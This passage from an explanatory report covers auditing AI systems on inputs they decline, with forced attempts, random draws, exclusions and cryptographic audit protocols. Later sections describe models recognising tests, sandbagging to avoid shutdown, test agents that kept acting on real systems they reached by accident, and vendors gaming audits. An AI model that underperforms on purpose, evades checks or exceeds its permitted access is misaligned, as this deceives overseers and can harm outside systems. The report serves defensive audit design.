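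An operator could instead tell all applicants that it approves a small random share of those it would otherwise reject. Nobody would know whether their own approval was random, so the notice would be less likely to change their behaviour. Asking each selected person for permission gives them more control, but the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. If 10% refuse, the auditor doesn't learn their outcomes and has to treat their applications like inputs excluded from the draw.

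Shadow attempts on scanned forms may need little more than ordinary data protection rules. When a failure can injure someone or put them in debt, people independent of the vendor should review the plan before the check begins. They can ask whether a shadow attempt would answer the same question, whether the sample is larger than necessary, and who will compensate anyone harmed. The lender in South Africa could expect to profit from what it learned, which is a reason not to leave these decisions to the company running the check.

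### Requests declined because they are harmful

For most declined inputs, the loss comes from a wrong answer, but for harmful requests, such as requests for instructions to make a weapon, it comes from a correct answer. For these requests, the last term of the cost formula becomes the probability of success times the loss per success, so the check becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more capable.

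A shadow attempt reduces this danger but does not remove it, because the instructions would still exist in the auditor's records and an expert would have to read them to judge whether they worked. The result would also do little to help estimate accuracy on declined inputs, since an operator who wants the system to keep refusing such requests does not need to know how well it would fulfil them.

The auditor should leave harmful requests out of the random draw and report how many it left out. If a developer needs to know whether a model could carry out a dangerous task, it can use tests designed for that purpose, with fictional targets and strict controls.

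### Isolating AI agents

An AI agent can send messages, change files or make purchases, so forcing it to attempt a task may have real effects even if the auditor only wants to score the result. To make a shadow attempt with an agent, the auditor needs an isolated environment that imitates the real setting but has no connection to it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how isolation can fail. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were told to break into fictional targets and that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left a connection open. For most of each run, the models treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

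An auditor who forces an agent to act would depend on the same kind of isolation as these runs did, although they were not forced attempts. The overall rate was about 1 in 23,500 (six runs in 141,006), but four of the six occurred in a single test scenario. A fault in an environment can affect every run that uses it, so an auditor who makes 200 forced attempts in one faulty environment could expose real systems 200 times.

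An auditor also cannot assume that someone will notice an incident quickly. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not detected the activity themselves.

The agent's own judgement is not a reliable safeguard either. One model stopped after it concluded that its target was real. An older model recognised that it had reached a real system and continued in all four of its runs. A third considered that its target might be real but wrongly decided that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models.

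Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the runs live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have helped too. It also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but the tests ran without them. An auditor may likewise have to switch off safeguards to force an attempt, leaving only the test's isolation to prevent harm. Forced attempts may be more dangerous than ordinary tests, because the agent may have declined some of the tasks for being unsafe.

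### Ways to reduce harm

Past records can sometimes replace new attempts. Corbin and colleagues could simulate their method because doctors had already ordered all the tests in their data. Statistical models can also estimate missing outcomes, but an auditor needs some real outcomes to check the estimates. Kozodoi and colleagues used Monedo's random loans for this check. When they judged credit-scoring models only by accepted applicants, their estimates of AUROC had a typical error of 0.123. A method that estimated the missing outcomes from existing credit scores reduced the error to 0.011. A lender could make a few random loans to test such a method, then rely on it until conditions change.

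Another approach is to randomise advice instead of decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether arrested people had to deposit money before their release. The experiment randomised only whether the judge saw a recommendation from a risk-assessment tool, so it did not release or detain anyone at random. Seeing the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

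This design gives less information than a forced attempt. It can show how the judge's error rates differ with and without the tool, but it gives only a range for how the tool alone would compare with the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still conclude that the tool alone would do worse than the judge, partly because it would require money from more people who would not have committed a new crime if released without paying.

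If someone must act on the forced answers, a reviewer can check them first. In the draw of 200 forms, the system gets 40 wrong, and a reviewer who catches 90% of errors would let four through. The auditor should score the system's original answers, not the corrected ones. Review before an attempt, however, can change the sample. When the South African loan officers refused some of the marked applicants, they may have prevented losses, but they also kept the researchers from learning whether those applicants would have repaid.

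The auditor can also set a limit on losses. With the invented loans, a limit of $18,000 would stop the draw after 30 defaults, or about 100 loans if the default rate is 30%. A draw that always stops on a default overstates the default rate on average, in this case by about 0.7 percentage points. The confidence sequences described earlier remain valid under such a rule.

A limit works only if results arrive before the attempts are finished. Card disputes can take two months, and Monedo counted a loan as bad only after three months of missed payments. A lender that makes 200 loans in a week could reach its limit long after it has paid out all the money. It could instead make 25 loans at a time and wait four months for the results of each batch, but the 200 loans would then take 32 months.

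The auditor can draw more hazardous inputs with a lower probability. Suppose, unlike in the original example, that 400 of the 4,000 declined inputs are hazardous to attempt. Drawing 200 inputs with equal probability would include about 20 hazardous ones. The auditor could instead draw 5 hazardous inputs and 195 others, then weight the results to correct for the unequal probabilities. If the system is 80% accurate on both kinds, the standard error for the declined inputs rises only from 2.8 to 3.1 percentage points. Five attempts are too few for a precise estimate of accuracy on the hazardous inputs alone, but the overall estimate still covers them.

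### How exclusions affect the estimate

Sometimes even one attempt at an input would be too dangerous, so the auditor has to exclude it. Excluded inputs have no chance of being drawn, so weighting can't correct for their absence.

The 400 hazardous inputs are 10% of those declined and 4% of all 10,000 inputs. Excluding them from forced attempts therefore leaves 4 points of overall accuracy unknown. If the system gets 80% of the other 3,600 declined inputs right, overall accuracy is at least 0.57 + 0.36 × 0.80 = 85.8% and at most 89.8%, before allowing for sampling error. The range was 40 points wide before the auditor forced any attempts.

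The auditor could instead report a single accuracy figure that covers only the 9,600 inputs that are not excluded. That figure is (5,700 + 2,880)/9,600 = 89.4%, and the auditor should report the 400 exclusions beside it.

A vendor who chooses the exclusions can use them to hide poor performance. Suppose the system gets 3,200 of the 4,000 declined inputs right, but only 80 of a particular 400. If the vendor has those 400 excluded as hazardous, accuracy on the remaining declined inputs is 3,120/3,600, or 86.7%. An auditor who applied that figure to all 4,000 would put overall accuracy at 91.7% instead of the true 89%. The auditor can avoid this mistake by reporting the full range, from 88.2% if the system gets all 400 excluded inputs wrong to 92.2% if it gets them all right. The auditor should also write the exclusion rule before the draw and have someone independent of the vendor apply it.

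The South African experiment excluded 705 of about 2,900 applicants, so the repayment rate for all applicants would have remained uncertain by about 24 percentage points even if the officers had followed every instruction from the computer. The uncertainty can be larger for a particular group. If the 400 excluded inputs all came from one clinic that had sent 500, the system's accuracy for that clinic would be uncertain by 80 points, compared with 4 for the whole audit.

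## Whether a system can recognise the check and distort it

A random draw gives the auditor a fair sample of the declined inputs, but the auditor still relies on the system to answer them as well as it can. If the system can tell a forced attempt from its ordinary work, it or its vendor may treat the two differently. The system may refuse to answer, answer less well than it could, or change which inputs it declines once it has detected the check. The system or its vendor may also learn in advance which inputs the auditor will draw.

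The table applies these distortions to the running example, in which an undistorted check finds 160 of 200 forced attempts right.

| What happens | Right answers | Accuracy on declined inputs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 160 of 200 | 80% | 89% |
| The system refuses 30 inputs it would get wrong, and the auditor leaves them out | 160 of 170 | 94% | 95% |
| The system refuses 30 inputs it would get right, and the auditor counts them as wrong | 130 of 200 | 65% | 83% |
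| Reduced effort costs the system 40 right answers | 120 of 200 | 60% | 81% |
| The vendor knows the draw and corrects 20 wrong answers | 180 of 200 | 90% | 93% |
| The system declines 1,000 easy inputs as well as the usual 4,000 | 4,190 of 5,000 | 84% | 89% |

The estimate always falls when the system tries less hard, but refusals can raise or lower it, depending on how the auditor scores them. A vendor who knows the draw in advance will usually raise the estimate, because vendors who intervene generally want a better score, but one who wanted the system to look incapable could lower it.

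In the last row, the system would get 990 of the extra 1,000 inputs right. As in the earlier example of Anna and David, extra caution raises accuracy on declined inputs but leaves overall accuracy unchanged. The 84% figure is correct for the period of the audit but not for the system's normal work. Coverage would also fall from 60% to 50%, so the auditor should compare coverage before and after the vendor learned of the check. The auditor can also draw from inputs the system declined before then, since it can't revise those decisions.

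### Bounds on refused attempts

Suppose the system refuses 30 of the 200 forced attempts, gets 140 right and gets 30 wrong. Its accuracy on the draw is 70% (140/200) if it would have got all the refused inputs wrong, and 85% (170/200) if it would have got them all right. Overall accuracy is therefore between 85% and 91%. Sampling error widens the range for declined inputs to roughly 64% to 90%.

A larger draw would reduce the sampling error but not the 15-point gap, which equals the share of forced attempts that the system refuses. The auditor can narrow the gap only by getting answers to refused inputs, and each answer removes half a point.

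Leaving out the refusals gives 140/170, or 82%. This is correct only if the system would do as well on the inputs it refused as on those it answered, the same assumption that made accuracy on attempted inputs misleading. Pan and colleagues count a refusal as wrong, which gives the lower limit, 70%. Their rule removes any advantage from refusing hard inputs, but the auditor should report the upper limit too.

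The range can be very wide when people carry out the forced attempts. The South African loan officers made only 172 of the 325 loans that the computer had marked for approval, and about 123 borrowers repaid in full. The full repayment rate for all 325 could therefore have been between 38% and 85%.

### How the scoring rule sets the incentive

Whether a system or its vendor gains by failing a forced attempt depends on how the auditor uses the result. Choe and colleagues give an example of two classifiers with 100 inputs each. Both are always right on the first 50. On the other 50, classifier A is right 80% of the time and classifier B 60%. Each declines 40 of those 50.

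| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right among the 60 attempted | 58 | 56 |
| Right among the 40 declined, if forced | 32 | 24 |
| Counterfactual score | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Quality score | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The counterfactual score counts right answers on all 100 inputs, so A scores higher. The quality score adds the right answers on attempted inputs to the *wrong* answers on declined ones. A gets 58 + 8 = 66 out of 100 and B gets 56 + 16 = 72, so B scores higher even though it is less accurate on both kinds of input.

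The quality score mentioned earlier, from Condessa and colleagues' *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015), reaches its maximum of 1 only when a classifier is right on everything it attempts and wrong on everything it declines. They assume the evaluator already has the withheld predictions, so a classifier in their setting cannot change them.

That opportunity arises when an auditor has to force the answers. For a given record on attempted inputs, the two scores always have the same sum:

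counterfactual score + quality score = 2 × coverage × accuracy on attempted inputs + (1 − coverage)

For A, the two scores sum to 2 × 0.58 + 0.40 = 1.56, so if A changes how it acts on forced attempts to lower one score, it raises the other by the same amount. If A deliberately failed all 40 forced attempts, its counterfactual score would fall to 0.58 and its quality score would rise to 0.98.

An auditor can create the same incentive to fail forced attempts without using this formula. If a regulator fines vendors for declining inputs their systems could have handled, a vendor's best defence is a system that fails when forced. If a buyer looks only at accuracy on the inputs a system chooses to attempt, forced attempts don't affect the purchase, so the vendor has no reason to make the system perform well on them. The incentive to perform well is strongest when the buyer will use the system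 without the option to decline.

Tests for dangerous abilities can reward failure more directly. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that takes 50 tests and chooses one of five actions in each. More dangerous actions score higher, and the agent prefers high scores. If its total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it. Otherwise they release it, and it can then do as it likes.

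The agent's favourite action scores 78.4 on average, so with a threshold of 200 it would usually fail the evaluation by the third test. Its best strategy is to choose mostly the safest action, which scores 2.4. With a threshold of 1,000, the agent can choose its favourite action for about the first 5 to 10 tests before it has to hold back. The longer it expects to operate after release, the more it gains by underperforming during the tests. These results assume an agent that knows the threshold, wants to avoid shutdown and plans perfectly. They show how the incentive would affect such an agent, but they aren't evidence that current models respond to it.

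### What a system can learn from each design

A language model that declines a question and is then told to answer it can infer that someone is checking its refusals. Starting a new session hides the earlier refusal but brings back the second-try error described earlier. The auditor can avoid that error by rerunning all the inputs, or a random sample of them, without the option to decline.

Removing the model's option to decline in advance also keeps it from linking the forced attempt to a refusal, because it has not yet declined anything. But if its instructions normally include that option, the модel may recognise the check by the option's absence. An operator could make this cue less informative by also leaving the option out of some ordinary work in which a wrong answer does little harm.

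The vendor may detect the check even when the model can't. If the auditor submits every input twice, the model may detect nothing unusual in any one session, but the vendor can see from its records that the same 10,000 inputs arrived again. The auditor can keep the inputs from the vendor by running a copy of the system on separate computers, but must then check that the copy matches the system customers use.

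Some classifiers make a prediction before they decide whether to abstain. If the auditor can record each withheld prediction when it is made, the check needs no separate forced attempt that the classifier could recognise. The vendor could still alter the records. A language model that declines usually has no finished answer to record, so the auditor has to ask for one.

### Keeping the draw unpredictable

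The auditor should draw the sample of declined inputs only after the system's decisions to decline are final, and nobody should be able to predict the draw. Taking every twentieth declined input would also sample 5% of them, but a vendor who worked out the rule could arrange for easy inputs to fall in those places. A random-number generator prevents this. If the vendor suspects the auditor of choosing unfavourable inputs, the two can agree to base the draw on a public random number, such as a lottery result, published after the vendor hands over the log.

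Random selection protects the decisions to decline, but the vendor still learns which inputs are in the draw when the auditor sends them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this, citing a 2025 Reuters report. According to Reuters, Meta monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches itself and removed the advertisements it found, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

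Their paper deals with fairness audits, in which an auditor checks whether a model gives two groups favourable decisions about equally often. If the auditor tests 200 people from each group, changing one answer changes that group's rate by half a percentage point. A vendor who knows the audit set can therefore hide a one-point disparity by changing two answers.

Under the protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose, the vendor must answer a much larger set of inputs and commit to those answers before the auditor reads any of them. The steps are:

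1. The auditor and vendor agree on a large set of inputs.
2. The vendor runs its model on the whole set and gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so it can't change them later without detection.
3. The auditor reads a random sample of the answers through *private information retrieval*, a method of looking up an entry in a database without revealing which entry it is.

The method is fast enough for practical use. With a database of one gibibyte, each lookup took about 0.12 seconds.

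If the full set contains 2,000 people and the audit set 400, both split equally between the groups, the paper's formula gives the number of changes that would let the vendor pass with 95% probability:

(0.01 + √(2 × ln(4/0.05) ÷ 200)) × 1,000 = 220

The square root allows for chance variation in the audit set, since the vendor no longer knows whose answers will count. The 220 changes are sufficient, but the theorem doesn't prove they are necessary. By a normal approximation, if each group receives favourable decisions about half the time, about 84 changes would be enough, which is still many more than two.

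Changing more answers also makes detection more likely. Suppose the audit set includes five people's cases for which the auditor already knows the model's genuine answers, and the vendor has a 20% chance of recognising each case. The chance of catching at least one changed answer is about 2% if 2 of 400 answers are changed, 16% if 84 of 2,000 are changed, and 37% if 220 of 2,000 are changed. In the researchers' calculations for real data sets, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The chance remained very small for a data set on hate speech, in which the smaller group made up 8% of the inputs.

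An auditor could adapt the protocol to forced attempts by having the system answer all 4,000 declined forms and then scoring a secret random sample of 200 answers. A vendor who knew which answers were in the sample could raise the score from 80% to 90% by correcting 20 wrong ones. Without that knowledge, the vendor would have to correct about 400 of the 800 wrong answers to get the same increase. At 5 cents per form, running the system on all 4,000 forms costs $200, compared with $10 for only 200, but the scoring cost stays the same.

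The adaptation has two weaknesses. Ordinary users never see the system's answers to inputs it declines, so the auditor would struggle to find genuine answers to compare. Secrecy also doesn't stop a system from trying less hard on every forced attempt, because it can do that without knowing which answers the auditor will read.

### How well language models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models could distinguish tests from ordinary use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the interaction came from an evaluation. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model because wording that worked best for one could work poorly for another.

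The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 AUROC at telling tests from real interactions, where guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well the models recognise tests unprompted, because a direct question draws attention to the possibility. The scores are an upper limit only if the models answered honestly, which the researchers could not check. The models may also have relied partly on writing style. Every model rated transcripts of real use written by Claude models as less like tests than those written by GPT or Gemini models. In one experiment, which model wrote the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings of real transcripts. The benchmark didn't examine forced attempts, so it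 doesn't show whether a model could recognise a check from the missing option to decline.

Some models mention tests without being asked. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during its training. These rates come from particular sets of tests and don't describe how often the models would mention a check on ordinary questions. They are also likely to understate recognition, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

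Several experiments that Li and colleagues cite provide some evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. When researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognition, the models behaved differently on safety-related tasks. An auditor of declined inputs usually wants to measure accuracy on ordinary questions, where a model may have no reason to behave differently. The safety experiments make a change in accuracy plausible but don't establish how large it would be.

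### Underperforming on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test *sandbagging*. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained five language models. Some did worse on certain tests than they could have, while the others had odd habits that didn't reduce their accuracy. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had trained them.

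The second team spent up to 160 person-hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. It wrongly judged all three honest models to be underperforming. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, while tossing a coin for each model would have averaged 2.5.

The game shows that skilled auditors can mistake deliberate underperformance for inability, and unusual behaviour for deliberate underperformance. An auditor should therefore be cautious about either explanation when a system does badly on forced attempts. The game doesn't show how often ordinary models underperform, because the first team deliberately made its models hard to catch. It also involved only one group of auditors, and both underperforming models came from the same original model.

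### When no audit strategy beats random sampling

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that, under certain conditions, an auditor can guard against manipulation no better by choosing inputs cleverly than by drawing them at random. Their proof concerns a platform that answers honestly during the audit but may change its model afterwards. The only restriction is that the new model must give the same answers on inputs already checked, because the auditor could ask about those again.

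The paper, like the later protocol, uses the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. It measures the remaining uncertainty by the largest possible disagreement about that difference between two models that both match the audited answers. If the platform's model can fit any pattern of answers, the uncertainty is

2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 2 audited)

The formula depends on how many members of each group the auditor chose, not on which ones. Every unaudited answer can still change, whatever the audited answers were. A random sample with the same number from each group therefore gives as strong a guarantee as any other strategy, including one that chooses each question based on earlier answers.

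The guarantee is weak for small samples. The difference between the groups can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and auditing 10% of each group narrows that range only from 2 to 1.8.

The proof assumes a finite number of inputs, yes-or-no answers, and an auditor who knows which group each input belongs to. The argument extends to models that can fit any answers on a limited number of inputs and remain accurate on the rest. The extension sets a minimum level of uncertainty for every strategy, but doesn't prove that random sampling reaches it. With simpler models, an auditor who knows what kind of model the platform uses can sometimes do better than random sampling.

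The researchers also tested four types of model on three data sets. The most flexible models left nearly the maximum uncertainty on two of the data sets when the auditor checked 10% of the inputs. For most combinations of model type and data set, a platform could choose the hardest version to audit and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

The theorem doesn't cover accuracy on declined inputs, but similar reasoning applies. Suppose the auditor forces attempts on 200 of the 4,000 declined inputs and finds that 160 are right, and the vendor then replaces the system with one that gives the same answers on those 200. The new system could get all the other 3,800 wrong or all of them right, so its accuracy on the 4,000 could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. Choosing a different 200 would leave just as many unchecked.

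The estimate of 80%, with a margin of 5.5 points, applies only to the system that was tested. To apply it to the system that customers use, the auditor needs evidence that the two are the same. The vendor could provide a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, and the auditor could repeat the draw later without notice on new inputs.

### Comparing the system with independent solvers

Independent solvers can help an auditor judge whether a poor result is suspicious. Suppose clerks read 98% of the attempted forms correctly and 92% of the declined ones, while the system reads 95% of the attempted forms but only 50% of a forced sample of 200 declined ones. The system is 3 points behind the clerks on attempted forms and 42 points behind on declined ones. If the clerks and the system each read 200 declined forms, the margin of error on the second gap is about 8 points, so chance can't explain why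 it is so much larger than the first.

The system may be failing on purpose, but an honest system could produce the same figures. The system declined these forms, perhaps because it reads smudged scans badly, and the clerks had no part in that choice. The better a system is at declining inputs it would get wrong, the further behind the clerks it is likely to fall when forced to attempt them. A large gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the system failed deliberately.

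The auditor should keep the clerks' results private until the vendor has committed to the system's answers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about fairness audits in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. An auditor may use reference data to decide which answers are plausible from an honest platform. If the platform knows how the auditor decides, and some set of answers would be both plausible and fair, the platform can give those answers. Similarly, a vendor who knew the clerks' results could keep the system's gap within a range that looked normal.

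An auditor can separate inability from holding back by changing only the suspected cause of difficulty and still forcing the system to attempt the forms. If the system reads 95% of the declined forms when given clean scans of them, smudging probably caused the earlier failures. If it still fails on half of the clean scans, smudging can't be the main reason. The auditor should then look for other difficulties, such as unusual handwriting, and for anything about the forced condition that lowers performance. To help test for an effect of forcing, the auditor can include forms that the system previously chose to read and read correctly.

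A score far below chance can also be informative. A system with no knowledge would get about 50 of 200 four-option questions right by guessing, and the probability of it getting 30 or fewer right is less than 1 in 1,000. A system that scored this low might be using knowledge of the right answers to avoid them, although a set of misleading questions could have the same effect.

The order of the scores may provide another clue. In the model by Dyer and colleagues, a capable agent may score highly at first and then hold back as it approaches the threshold, whereas an incapable agent would score badly throughout. The researchers propose a statistical test that uses only the sequence of scores, so an auditor could apply it without access to a model's internal workings. They tested it in simulations of simple agents, so its reliability with language models is unknown.

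An auditor who can train a copy of the system has a stronger test. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every model that had learned to underperform. One example is unlikely to teach a difficult skill, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, perhaps because a demonstration can also clarify the task. The auditor should therefore give the same demonstration to similar models known to be honest and compare the improvements. Models that underperform without having been trained to by researchers may also respond less readily.

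If the cause remains unclear, the system was still 50% accurate when forced, but its ability may be higher. To be cautious, a hospital deciding whether to rely on the system's readings can use the 50% figure, while an evaluator checking a model for a dangerous ability would assume that the model can do more than it showed.
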